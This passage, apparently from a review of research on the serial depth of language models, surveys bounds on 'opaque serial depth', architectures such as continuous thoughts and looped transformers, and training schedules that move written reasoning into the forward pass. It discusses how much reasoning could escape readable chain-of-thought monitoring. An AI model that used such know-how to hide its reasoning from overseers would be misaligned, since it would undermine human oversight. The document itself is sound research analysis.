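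Liu and colleagues propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: cellular automata, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decision problems and mathematical question answering. Their clearest example is the cellular automaton Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine the next row from the current one, yet Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. A general shortcut for predicting a distant row would therefore be a shortcut for every problem in P, and complexity theorists doubt that such a shortcut exists. The argument for mechanics is similar, because physicists have shown how to build a computer, in principle, out of colliding billiard balls.

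The case for mathematical questions is less convincing as a test of FIT. Liu and colleagues point out that a school maths problem can be drawn as a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, and that evaluating such graphs is among the hardest problems in P to do in parallel. But that result applies to graphs that can grow without limit, and a typical school problem has only a handful of quantities. They also cite experiments on maths benchmarks in which longer chains of reasoning did better than majority votes among several answers, for the same number of tokens. This is good evidence that writing out reasoning in series works better than writing it out in parallel, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't have done some of the steps without writing them out.

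Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are about the worst case. A parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, or give good enough approximate answers. The hypothesis also rests on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems in P have no efficient parallel solution.

### Counting the depth of a real model

Asymptotic results don't give a figure for a particular model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues made opaque serial depth something one can calculate. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. A function's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, excluding circuits large enough to look up every answer. Opaque serial depth is the greatest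 such depth between points that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are tokens.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The main rule is that adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, because the additions can run in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

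- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by weights and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the activation function, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. They did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the smallest, with one billion parameters and 26 layers, the sum is

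19 + 22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 17 + 12 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. The 19 is for reading in a token. Twenty-two layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text, so their depth grows slightly with its length, and the last two numbers are for producing the output. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens the bound is 4,490. The bounds for the larger models are 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grows 27-fold while the depth grows only 2.6-fold.

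These figures aren't comparable with the Aether post's threshold of 10,000, which is a count of whole operations such as matrix multiplications. One such operation can take a dozen levels in this kind of circuit. The largest Gemma 3 hasn't crossed into neuralese, even though its figure is 11,662.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes bounds automatically. Its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than dense models. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design and 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model of similar active size. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of the experts, because the mixture-of-experts design has 28 layers while the Gemma model has 48, and they ran the mixture-of-experts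 design on a text of only 512 tokens.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a version that companies could use to report how much silent serial computation their models allow. In this version, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and the circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. Tokens count as readable only if the model learned to produce them from human-understandable material, its vocabulary has not gained tokens that lack a human-understandable meaning, and nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during training still counts as readable, because Redwood wanted a measure that companies could calculate before training begins.

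Under these rules, the smallest Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier bound for the same network. The absolute number therefore depends heavily on the accounting. Comparisons between models measured in the same way are more informative. For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and if past trends continue, depth will double only every three to four years. Even here the count can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high mainly because each layer repeats a cheap normalisation many times on just 16 numbers, and Redwood itself regards this as a flaw in the definition.

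### Designs that raise the limit

Depth grows much faster when a model can carry its hidden states forward without turning them into text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give bounds for several designs, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the hidden state and S the number of latent steps. Constant factors are left out:

| Design | What the model carries forward unread | Bound on opaque serial depth |
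|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | nothing from late layers back to early ones | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | a state that each layer passes to the next token | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thoughts, as in Coconut | the final hidden state, which re-enters at the first layer | S × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable long-term memory | vectors that the model stores and reads back later | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

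Recurrent layers pass information along the text as well as up through the layers, so the length of the text is added to the depth of the network. Continuous thoughts feed the output of the top layer back into the bottom one, so the depth is multiplied by the number of steps. If the smallest Gemma 3 took a thousand such steps, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

Some designs that look recurrent gain much less. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually updates a hidden state token by token, but the same calculation can also be done in parallel. Redwood therefore finds its depth only moderately higher than a transformer's, and Liu and colleagues say that, like transformers, it can't solve inherently serial problems in general. They reach the same conclusion about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine their whole output over many rounds. They prove that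 if the underlying network is limited to TC⁰, the diffusion model is too, however many refinement rounds it runs, provided that it is well trained and its output size stays fixed.

Looped models fall in between. Running the whole stack of layers k times multiplies the depth by k, so a 60-layer model that loops twice is as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. If the number of loops is fixed, the TC⁰ limit still applies. Exceeding that limit requires more loops for longer problems.

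According to Redwood, some press reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be a looped transformer. Responding to concerns about its architecture, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood thinks the models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were and still fit his statement. That would be a large increase for an ordinary transformer, but tiny compared with the depth a thousand continuous thoughts would add.

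### What a bound on depth leaves open

The upper bound on reasoning steps in one forward pass depends only on the architecture, so Gemma 3 with random weights has the same bound as the trained model. Training a model to do several written steps within one forward pass doesn't change the bound either, even though the model then does more reasoning without writing it out. When a problem needs few enough sequential steps to fit within the bound, we can't determine from the bound whether the model works through those steps in the forward pass, recalls a memorised answer or fails.

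The bounds don't translate into a number of hops either. Most of the 11,662 levels in the largest Gemma 3 go into adding up products inside its 62 layers. If each hop took one layer, the model could do 62 hops in series. But in the Anthropic experiments on two-hop questions, swapping the answer took effect about 17% of the network's depth later than swapping the bridge. If every hop took that much depth, only about six would fit. This is a crude estimate from one family of models, and a hop may take more or less depth depending on where a model stores the facts.

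Wang and colleagues chose the weights for the doubling construction by hand, and they stress that being able to express a solution doesn't make it efficient to learn. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that limited depth might even help learning by leaving fewer candidate solutions to search, though they say they have no evidence for this.

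## Why long chains are hard to learn from answers alone

The question behind REACH is whether gradient descent can find weights like those in the doubling construction. For long chains, the answer depends on the training data. If the data contain only hard questions and their final answers, theory suggests that the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Training can be fast if the data also include the intermediate results or shorter versions of the same questions.

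### The tables a learner has to infer

Wang and colleagues study learning on the chains from their doubling construction, a task they call k-fold composition. Each of the k hops applies one hidden table and one table from the prompt, and each table rearranges N items. The hidden tables are the same in every example but never appear in the input, so the learner must infer them from the answers and store them in its weights.

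With ten items and eight hops, there are (10!)⁸, or about 3 × 10⁵², possible sets of hidden tables. Each answer is one of ten items, so no learner could identify the right set from fewer than 53 examples. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for N items and k hops, on the order of kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the tables. A learner with unlimited time could check every possible set against those examples, so the difficulty lies in finding the tables in a reasonable amount of time.

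### Gradient descent as a series of averages

To prove that something is hard for gradient descent, theorists often study a simpler learner that uses statistical queries. This learner submits a function of an input and its answer, such as "1 if the first table sends item 3 to item 5 and the answer is 7, otherwise 0". It receives only an estimate of that function's average over all possible examples, never the individual examples. The estimate can be off by up to a tolerance τ, and in the proof an adversary chooses the error.

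Gradient descent works much like learning from statistical queries, because each update is an average over examples. Wang and colleagues split the update for the usual training loss into a part that doesn't depend on the hidden tables and a part that is exactly a set of statistical queries, one for each weight, about how a small change to that weight would affect the score of the correct answer. An average over n random examples is typically off by about 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to roughly 1/τ² examples. Wang and colleagues describe the connection as heuristic because sampling errors are random rather than adversarial.

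They prove that any learner of this kind, trained only on k-fold examples, needs at least N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of at most N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. For gradient descent, this means that either the training time or the number of examples has to grow exponentially with the number of hops. Doubling the length of the chain roughly squares the time or number of examples needed. The bound applies to any learner that relies on such averages, so a larger network doesn't avoid it.

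### Why a half-right chain looks like a wrong one

The reason for the exponential cost is visible in a formula from the proof. Suppose a learner has a guess for every hidden table, and the guess for hop i is right for mᵢ of the N items. Rearranged slightly, the formula for how often the guesses produce the correct final answer is

accuracy = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × the product over all hops of (mᵢ − 1)/(N − 1)

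The first term, 1/N, is what chance alone would give. A perfect table contributes a factor of 1 to the product. A random table is right for one item on average, which contributes a factor of 0 and makes the whole product 0, however accurate the other hops are. If seven of eight tables are perfect and the eighth is right for only one item, the final answers are no better than chance.

Partly correct tables don't help much either. The figures below assume ten items and a guess that is right for four of them at some hops and all ten at the others. The last column gives the approximate number of examples needed to tell the guess from chance, using the 1/τ² rule.

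| Hops where the guess is right for only 4 of 10 items | Accuracy | Examples needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 11 |
| 2 | 20% | 100 |
| 4 | 11.1% | 8,100 |
| 8 | 10.014% | 53 million |

Gradient descent relies on small improvements having a measurable effect. If each of the eight tables has four of its ten items right, getting a fifth right in one table raises accuracy by less than 0.005 percentage points. If the other seven tables are already perfect, the same change raises accuracy from 40% to 50%. The gradient is therefore useful only once most of the chain is right, and a network starting from random weights has no obvious way to reach that point.

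These numbers are only an illustration, because a network's loss is more finely graded than its accuracy. The proof covers every possible query. Wang and colleagues construct a very large family of hidden tables whose answers are almost uncorrelated with one another. If the adversary replies "0" to every query, each reply rules out only a small fraction of the family, and the learner runs out of queries long before it can identify the right table.

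### Shorter chains make the difference

The same task becomes manageable when the data include shorter chains. Wang and colleagues prove this first for a curriculum that trains the network on one-hop questions, then two-hop, four-hop, and so on up to k. On one-hop questions, most of the tables in the prompt are irrelevant to the answer, so their effects average out. Only the hidden tables remain in the gradient for the first attention layer, and one large update writes them into the weights. When the two-hop questions arrive, the second layer only has to learn to join two hops that the first layer already computes. Each later stage repeats this with chains twice as long.

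This takes at most on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With N = 10 items and k = 8 hops, the bound is about 4 billion, so it isn't a practical estimate. But it does establish slower growth, since doubling the length of the chain multiplies the bound by 16 instead of squaring it.

A second theorem gives the same guarantee when the network trains on all the lengths at once instead of in order. An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, so its output contains nothing that the layers above could learn from, and their gradients are zero. Once the first layer has learned single hops, the second layer starts to receive a nonzero gradient, and then the third does. The layers therefore learn in the same order as they would under a curriculum, one per update.

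Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on a standard transformer with learned embeddings and the usual feedforward layers. They used the Adam optimiser to train it on 100,000 examples, split evenly among 1-, 2- and 4-fold problems, and it learned the 4-fold task. Another transformer, trained only on 4-fold problems, failed to learn it. Only about a third of the mixed examples were 4-fold, so the shorter problems helped more than extra 4-fold problems would have. A 4-fold problem is also a short chain, which suggests that the difficulty isn't confined to the very large inputs that asymptotic theorems describe. But this is a single comparison on one artificial task, and much longer training might have changed the outcome.

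The assumptions behind the positive theorems make learning somewhat easier. The transformer can read its input in both directions, the number of hops is a power of two, and Wang and colleagues fix, rather than train, the value matrices, which determine what an attention layer copies from one position to another. These matrices contain no information about the hidden tables. But with this kind of data and a starting point of zero, their average gradient is zero, so something else would be needed to learn them.

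### Parity

The best-studied example of this difficulty is parity. The input is a string of bits, and the task is to determine whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. Wang and colleagues note that even a shallow network can represent parity, while tasks like theirs are believed to need more layers as the chain grows. Lack of depth therefore doesn't explain why a network fails to learn parity.

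There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose a hidden subset of 32 bits from 64. Partial progress helps even less here than in a chain of tables, because any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that has identified 31 of the 32 bits is still 50% accurate.

Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, start from an earlier result that puts a limit on how much the gradient can depend on the hidden subset:

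variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ F² / number of subsets

where F is a bound on how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets, the part of the gradient that depends on the right one is typically less than a billionth of F. A little noise is enough to drown it out.

That result concerns averages over all possible inputs. Kim and Suzuki extend it to finite training sets, in which two parities can look related by coincidence. If the network trains only on final answers and its gradients contain small errors, which an adversary may choose, it can't do appreciably better than always answering 0, halfway between the two possible answers of −1 and 1. They prove this for any polynomial number of updates when there are exponentially many training examples, but only up to a particular polynomial number when there are polynomially many. This guarantee is stronger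 with more data because the coincidental relationships between parities weaken.

The task becomes easier to learn when training also supplies the intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki split the 32 hidden bits into 16 pairs and compute the parity of each pair, then combine those results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This gives 31 results, the last of which is the answer. They trained a one-layer transformer to predict each result in turn, using teacher forcing so that it always had the correct earlier results. In theory, the model can learn the task for d bits in a single gradient update, using slightly more than d² examples.

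To predict the first of these results, the network has to find two relevant bits among 64, and there are only 2,016 possible pairs. Across the training examples, the correct pair always matches the target, while any other pair matches it about half the time. Even a moderately accurate average shows this difference, so the update shifts attention towards the correct pair. The same happens for all 31 results at once, because teacher forcing makes each a separate small problem.

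A single update sounds more impressive than it is, since Kim and Suzuki choose the size of the update carefully and give the network a feedforward layer that already turns the average of two bits into their parity. Their experiments used smaller updates, with 100,000 strings of 64 bits. For a hidden subset of 32 bits:

- With only the final answer as a target, the model failed completely, and adding layers didn't help.
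- With all the intermediate results as targets and teacher forcing, it solved the task.
- With the same targets but its own earlier outputs as input, it improved on the intermediate steps for a while, became unstable, and never beat chance on the final answer.
- With an added filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones were reliable, it solved the task without teacher forcing.

For the filtered version, the theory gives log₂ k updates, or five for 32 bits, one for each level of pairs.

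The model that failed completely ran through 31 steps and fed its outputs back in, like the others, but nothing in its training specified what those steps should contain. The experiment therefore compares steps that have correct targets with steps that don't, rather than comparing reasoning in text with reasoning in hidden states.

Parity is hard only for some algorithms. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of equations, finds the subset from about as many examples as there are bits, because it combines individual examples instead of averaging over them. Kim and Suzuki point out that stochastic gradient descent could therefore, in principle, learn parity in polynomial time too. The known way to do this requires intricately designed starting weights, which ordinary training doesn't use.

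### What supervised steps make learnable

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, had already proved an exponential gap of this kind for recurrent networks. Their result applies well beyond parity. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time can be broken into a polynomial number of simple logic gates, and a network can learn the function efficiently if the training data include the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm from inputs and answers alone.

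Small errors at each step have a limited effect on the final answer, because its chance of being wrong is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 31 steps fails once in a thousand times, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

In experiments, a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, learned the task easily when trained with the intermediate parities. Without them, it had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than two million training steps. When a model did learn, its accuracy passed 95% very soon after it first rose above chance. This is what one would expect if partial solutions barely reduce the loss and the training signal appears only when the model is close to a full solution.

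Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that a linear predictor, which on its own can't compute whether two bits differ, can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function if the training data spell out the computation in small enough steps. Each written token is first a target and then an input for the next step, so one difficult learning problem becomes many easy ones. In an experiment, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers learned from worked solutions to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

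Training on written reasoning requires someone to provide the steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity, and shows that it trades off against the power of the model. With a richer class of predictors, parity over n bits needs only on the order of log n intermediate tokens instead of n, but learning it takes more data or more computation. A capable network can therefore take larger steps between the tokens it writes, so some of the reasoning happens inside the weights even when the model writes its reasoning out.

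More recently, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended these guarantees to tasks that look more like reasoning. It trains a one-layer transformer to find a path through a tree from a list of the tree's branches. To find the path from the root to a leaf, the transformer learns to write out the path from the leaf to the root first and then reverse it. Working backward is easier because each node has only one parent but can have several children, most of which don't lead to the right leaf. One attention head finds the next node, and another tracks whether the path has reached the root. The solution also works on trees that weren't in the training data, so the network hasn't just memorised paths.

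### Room to write is not enough

So far, every success with written steps has depended on data that contain those steps. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study models that have space to write but no examples of what to write.

Their main test is the cycle task. The model receives a shuffled list of links between 2n points. The links form either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each, and the model must decide whether two marked points are in the same ring. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the model learns nothing about the answer unless it considers at least n links together.

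They use this to define a task's globality degree, which is the smallest number of input tokens that together give information about the answer beyond what a simple count of all the tokens gives. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently start to learn a task if and only if this number stays constant as the inputs get longer. The paper calls the obstacle the globality barrier in one version and the locality barrier in another. For a version of the cycle task with three rings, they prove that ordinary gradient descent does not do noticeably better than a trivial guess, for any transformer of polynomial size with random starting weights.

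In practice, a transformer with 10 million parameters couldn't learn the task for rings of seven or more points within 100,000 iterations, even though it saw 512 new examples in each iteration, or about 51 million in all. Models with up to 85 million parameters also needed roughly exponentially more training as the rings grew.

Abbe and colleagues then let the model write intermediate tokens before answering, but trained it only on the answer. Their proof that training fails still applies, because the tokens add memory and computation, and a shortage of these didn't cause the failure. When the training data included suitable intermediate steps, each depending on only a few earlier tokens, transformers learned the task efficiently.

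A long chain of reasoning is hard to learn when the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, and this is equally true whether the model reasons silently or in writing. The earlier experiment, in which GPT-2 gained nothing from latent steps trained only on final answers, is consistent with this and doesn't by itself show that the steps failed because they were latent. The advantage of written reasoning is that people have already written down worked solutions, which can serve as training targets.

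### From random tables to ordinary text

All these proofs of failure concern puzzles designed so that no part of the solution is informative without the rest. The hidden tables and subsets are random, and the inputs are uniform. Real problems rarely meet these conditions. Abbe and colleagues first tried a less careful version of their task, with 24 links placed at random among 24 points and connected pairs at most four links apart. The transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 iterations. Further tests suggested that it had mostly learned a shortcut based on how many links a point has, since points with many links are more likely to be connected to something. Gradient descent can start by learning regularities like this, but that does not necessarily lead to step-by-step reasoning.

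Ordinary text is also full of short chains. Encyclopedias give ages at death and the periodic table separately, as one-hop examples. By the time a model is trained on a question that combines them, like the Tesla question, it may need to learn only how to join two lookups it can already do. A model trained only on Tesla questions would have to learn both sets of facts at the same time, from the names of elements alone. Learning from ordinary text is close to the mixed training that Wang and colleagues analyse. The order in which layers learn in their proof resembles the order in OLMo 7B, which nearly always learned the individual facts before it combined them.

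The lower bound is therefore not much of an obstacle for two hops, because the exponent is small and the data contain plenty of the easier examples. The guarantee for mixed data may not extend to longer chains, because it assumes training questions at every doubling of length (one hop, two, four, eight). It is unclear how often ordinary text includes a question with eight dependent steps followed directly by its answer. People who work through a question that long tend to show at least some of the steps, which would teach a model to write them out too.

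The theorems also don't establish which tasks need their steps spelled out, and Wies and colleagues say this is still poorly understood for practical networks. Their proof for parity uses a number of supervised steps proportional to the length of the input, and they say it is an open question whether a handful could be enough. Training does sometimes find a silent chain. Yang, Huang and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained deeper transformers to output the path from root to leaf directly. The researchers found that the network searched backward from the leaf towards the root, layer by layer.

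The proofs also assume training begins from random weights. A model that has already learned to write out its steps starts much closer to a solution, and further training might move those steps into the forward pass.

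## Training written steps into the weights

Researchers can move a model's written steps into its forward pass by deleting them gradually. The model first learns to write out its working. Training then continues with a few more written tokens missing each time, until the model answers directly. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, define the result in terms of two settings of the same network's weights, θ before and θ′ after:

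answer after one pass with θ′ = answer after T passes with θ

for every input. Only the answers have to match, so the new weights may get there by a different route from the written steps.

### Deleting the working a few tokens at a time

The idea began as distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce what another computes. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher model to write out its steps and collected one hidden state from each of its layers. A second network learned to predict those states from the question alone, and a third learned to produce the answer from them. The researchers then trained the second and third networks together on final answers. On school maths problems, this joint training made the predicted states impossible to translate back into readable steps. The teacher's steps were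 a useful starting point, but the networks were more accurate when they could depart from them, reaching 22% after joint training compared with 13% when the researchers kept the second network fixed and trained only the third.

With this method, the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium multiplied five-digit numbers with 96% accuracy, up from 2% when it trained on answers alone. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached only 10%, which suggests it had too few layers.

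A simpler method soon showed that 12 layers were enough. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, dropped the teacher and deleted the written steps directly, a procedure they call stepwise internalisation. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360, which the model writes with the digits of each number reversed: "8 4 + 0 6 3". The first deletion removes the 8, the next removes the 4, and after six deletions only the question and the answer remain. If x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the written tokens and y is the answer, then after s deletions training minimises

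−log P(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x)

After training to internalise the written steps, GPT-2 Small got 95% of five-digit multiplication problems right and 99% of nine-digit ones, for which the full working takes 246 tokens. When trained only on answers, it got no nine-digit problems right. The internalised model was also 11 times as fast as one that wrote out every step.

The procedure is fragile. Each deletion makes the loss jump, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser's running averages every time and occasionally deleted extra tokens in advance. On seven-digit problems, deleting 8 tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data) worked but deleting 16 did not. Deleting from the end of the working also did much worse than deleting from the beginning. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. On 11-digit problems the model never internalised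 all its working, though a partly internalised version was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing out the full working.

### How a two-layer model multiplies

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* examines what such a model computes. It uses four-digit multiplication and a transformer with two layers and four attention heads, the smallest setting in which internalisation worked and ordinary training failed. The internalised model and one trained only on answers both started from random weights and trained on 80,800 problems. After 13 epochs the internalised model got every test problem right. The answer-only model still got about 1% right after 60 epochs, and a larger one with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

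Both models write the answer one digit at a time, starting with the units digit. The internalised model therefore runs eight forward passes, and each pass can use the answer digits already written. This gives it some serial computation beyond its two layers, even though it writes no working.

To see what it has to compute, number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃. For answer digit k,

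running sum = all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry

The last digit of the running sum is the answer digit, and the rest carries over. In 8331 × 5015, the products for the hundreds digit (k = 2) add up to 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 18. Adding the carry of 1 from the tens gives a running sum of 19, so the model should write 9 and carry 1.

The internalised model spreads this work across token positions. At a given position, each first-layer attention head attends to a pair of digits, and the hidden state stores information about their product. When the model writes an answer digit, the second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the products it needs. For the hundreds digit, the position of b₀ holds a₂ × b₀, and the position of b₂ holds both a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂. The position of the first answer digit holds the two products that determine the carry. The links from digits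 to stored products to answer form a tree.

Two further tests support this account. A linear readout recovered the running sum much more accurately from the second layer of the internalised model than from that of the model trained on answers. In the internalised model, changing one input digit also affected the answer digits it should, whereas the model trained on answers missed many of the links between low input digits and middle answer digits.

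The written working went row by row, as in school long multiplication, with a running total after each row. The internalised model instead groups the products by answer digit and stores many of them in parallel. It didn't carry out the written steps one after another in successive layers, and with only two layers it hardly could have.

### Where training on answers stops

The model trained only on answers learns the two lowest digits and the highest digit almost immediately, and the third-lowest later. It never learns the four in between, which depend on combining many products. Once the model has learned the other digits, almost all the remaining error and gradients come from these four, but the loss stays flat. The model has reached a local optimum, where it gets about 81% of individual digits right but almost never a whole answer.

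*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* then repairs the training without using any written steps. The researchers attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to give the correct running sum at each answer digit:

total loss = loss on answer digits + λ × squared error in the running sums

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. The two-layer model now learned the middle digits too and reached 99% accuracy, with a similar tree of attention links.

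This is the study's clearest evidence that a model can learn to multiply without ever writing out its working. The paper describes the extra loss as an inductive bias, but the loss also gives the model intermediate results that the final answers don't spell out. It supplies the running sums as targets for the hidden states instead of as text. The result therefore fits the earlier proofs that supervised steps make hard functions learnable. The loss is also specific to multiplication, since someone has to know which intermediate values matter.

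Answer-only training doesn't always fail, either. In 2023 experiments by Deng and colleagues, which used pretrained models and ten times as many examples, GPT-2 Medium reached 76% on four-digit multiplication from answers alone. The smaller and larger versions of GPT-2 reached only 29% and 34%, and none of the three exceeded 2% on five digits. Easier examples can also take the place of written steps, as with chains of hidden tables. Deng, Choi and Shieber describe work by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems.

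### Parity in one forward pass

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that deleting written steps during training can teach a transformer to compute parity without them. Gradient methods can't practically learn long parities from answers alone, but they can when training supplies the intermediate results.

With 16 hidden bits, the working consists of 15 results: eight pairs, four groups of four, two groups of eight, and the answer. Deleting one result at a time would take 15 stages. The schedule in the proof, called Log-ICoT (ICoT stands for implicit chain of thought), blanks out a whole level at once and needs only log₂ 16 = 4:

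| Stage | Results blanked out | Results the model must predict | Layer that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | first |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | second |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | third |
| 4 | 14 | 1 | fourth |

The first stage works much like the single update that Kim and Suzuki analysed. In the second stage, the pair results are missing from the input, but the first layer now computes them, so the second layer can learn to combine them in the same way.

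The theorem covers the parity of k hidden bits among n input bits, where k is a power of two and grows in proportion to n. A transformer with log₂ k layers learns this parity in log₂ k gradient updates, each using slightly more than n² examples. For large enough n, the trained transformer then gives almost exactly the right answer in a single forward pass, with high probability over the training data.

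The proof depends on several design choices:

- Training changes only the attention weights, which depend on a token's position and not its content. As in Kim and Suzuki's proof, a fixed function computes the parity of two bits.
- Gates, which Huang and colleagues set in advance, allow each layer to write results for one level of the tree only. Without them, untrained layers would average many random bits into a nearly constant value and drown out the signal for later layers.
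- A special attention mask lets each result draw only on lower levels.
- After every update, the method rounds the attention weights to whole numbers. This cancels small changes to layers that have already learned their level.
- Zeros replace the deleted results, so the input keeps its full length.
- Each stage uses new examples and its own step size.

The gates and the mask give the network the structure of the computation, but not which bits are the hidden ones. The zeros matter too, because they act as filler tokens that give the single forward pass k − 1 extra positions, where the network can compute all the results of one level in parallel.

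Huang and colleagues also trained a four-layer version of this simplified transformer on 30 bits, 16 of them hidden. Training took 500 optimiser steps per stage, rather than one. The model reached 100% accuracy, and each layer's attention settled on the correct pairs. The researchers say that making the gates trainable and applying the schedule to large language models are still open problems. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer network with simplified attention. The network first learns parity with written steps, then keeps the ability as training removes the steps one at a time.

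### What the schedule contributes

These cases support part of REACH. Some weights carry out the computation without written steps, and gradient descent can find them and stay there with suitable help. Training on full-length problems and their answers did not find such weights for multiplication in the two-layer model, and according to theory it can't find them efficiently for parity. The help was information about the intermediate results, given either as written steps that were later removed or as targets for the hidden states.

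A model can also learn from help other than written steps. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer parity by training it on gradually harder problems and adding a continuous thought, an extra vector, at each stage. They supplied no intermediate results, but they did have to order the problems by difficulty. Without the continuous thoughts, the same sequence worked less and less well as the parities grew.

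Internalisation is much weaker evidence about preference. By the end of the schedule, the model can no longer write out its steps, so its silent answers don't show which route it would take if it had both. Earlier in training, when the data includes the full working, the model learns to write it out. The loss jumps after each deletion partly because the model still predicts the deleted token, so the jump isn't clear evidence that the model hadn't also been doing that step silently.

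Developers could deliberately use such a schedule to save the compute that written steps use, or distil written reasoning into the model, as Cirstea suggested they might. Silent reasoning might then become common even if gradient descent doesn't favour it, but the cause would be the developers' choice of training data and targets.

Training time is one obstacle for long chains. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shortens the written reasoning from 128 tokens to 8 by removing 8 tokens every 16 epochs, which takes 240 epochs for a fairly short chain. Even at the faster rate of 8 tokens per epoch, a chain of 10,000 tokens would take 1,250 epochs. Halving the chain at each stage would take only about 13 stages, but Huang and colleagues point out that ordinary reasoning has no obvious tree structure to show where to cut.

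### Beyond arithmetic

The results on word problems are mixed. Deng, Choi and Shieber tested stepwise internalisation on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with written steps that were bare equations of about 20 tokens. The last column below gives the share of the improvement from written steps that survived their deletion:

| Model | Trained on answers only | Internalised | With written steps | Share of improvement kept |
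|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Even Mistral scored 17 percentage points lower than when it wrote out its steps, and the two larger models kept a smaller share of the improvement than the two small ones. The larger models may have had too little training, since each run stopped after 24 hours on one graphics processor or 200 epochs, whichever came first, so the results don't show that internalisation gets worse with scale.

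Tsilivis and colleagues later trained four-layer transformers to track a changing state through 15 to 25 inputs, such as a counter that wraps round like a clock. Internalisation succeeded more often in wider networks than in deeper ones with the same number of parameters, which again suggests that the models don't give each written step its own layer. As the written steps were removed, accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution. An internalised model can therefore match the written version on familiar problems and still be less reliable elsewhere. Tsilivis and colleagues also cite work by Lin and colleagues in which internalised reasoning overfitted to particular patterns.

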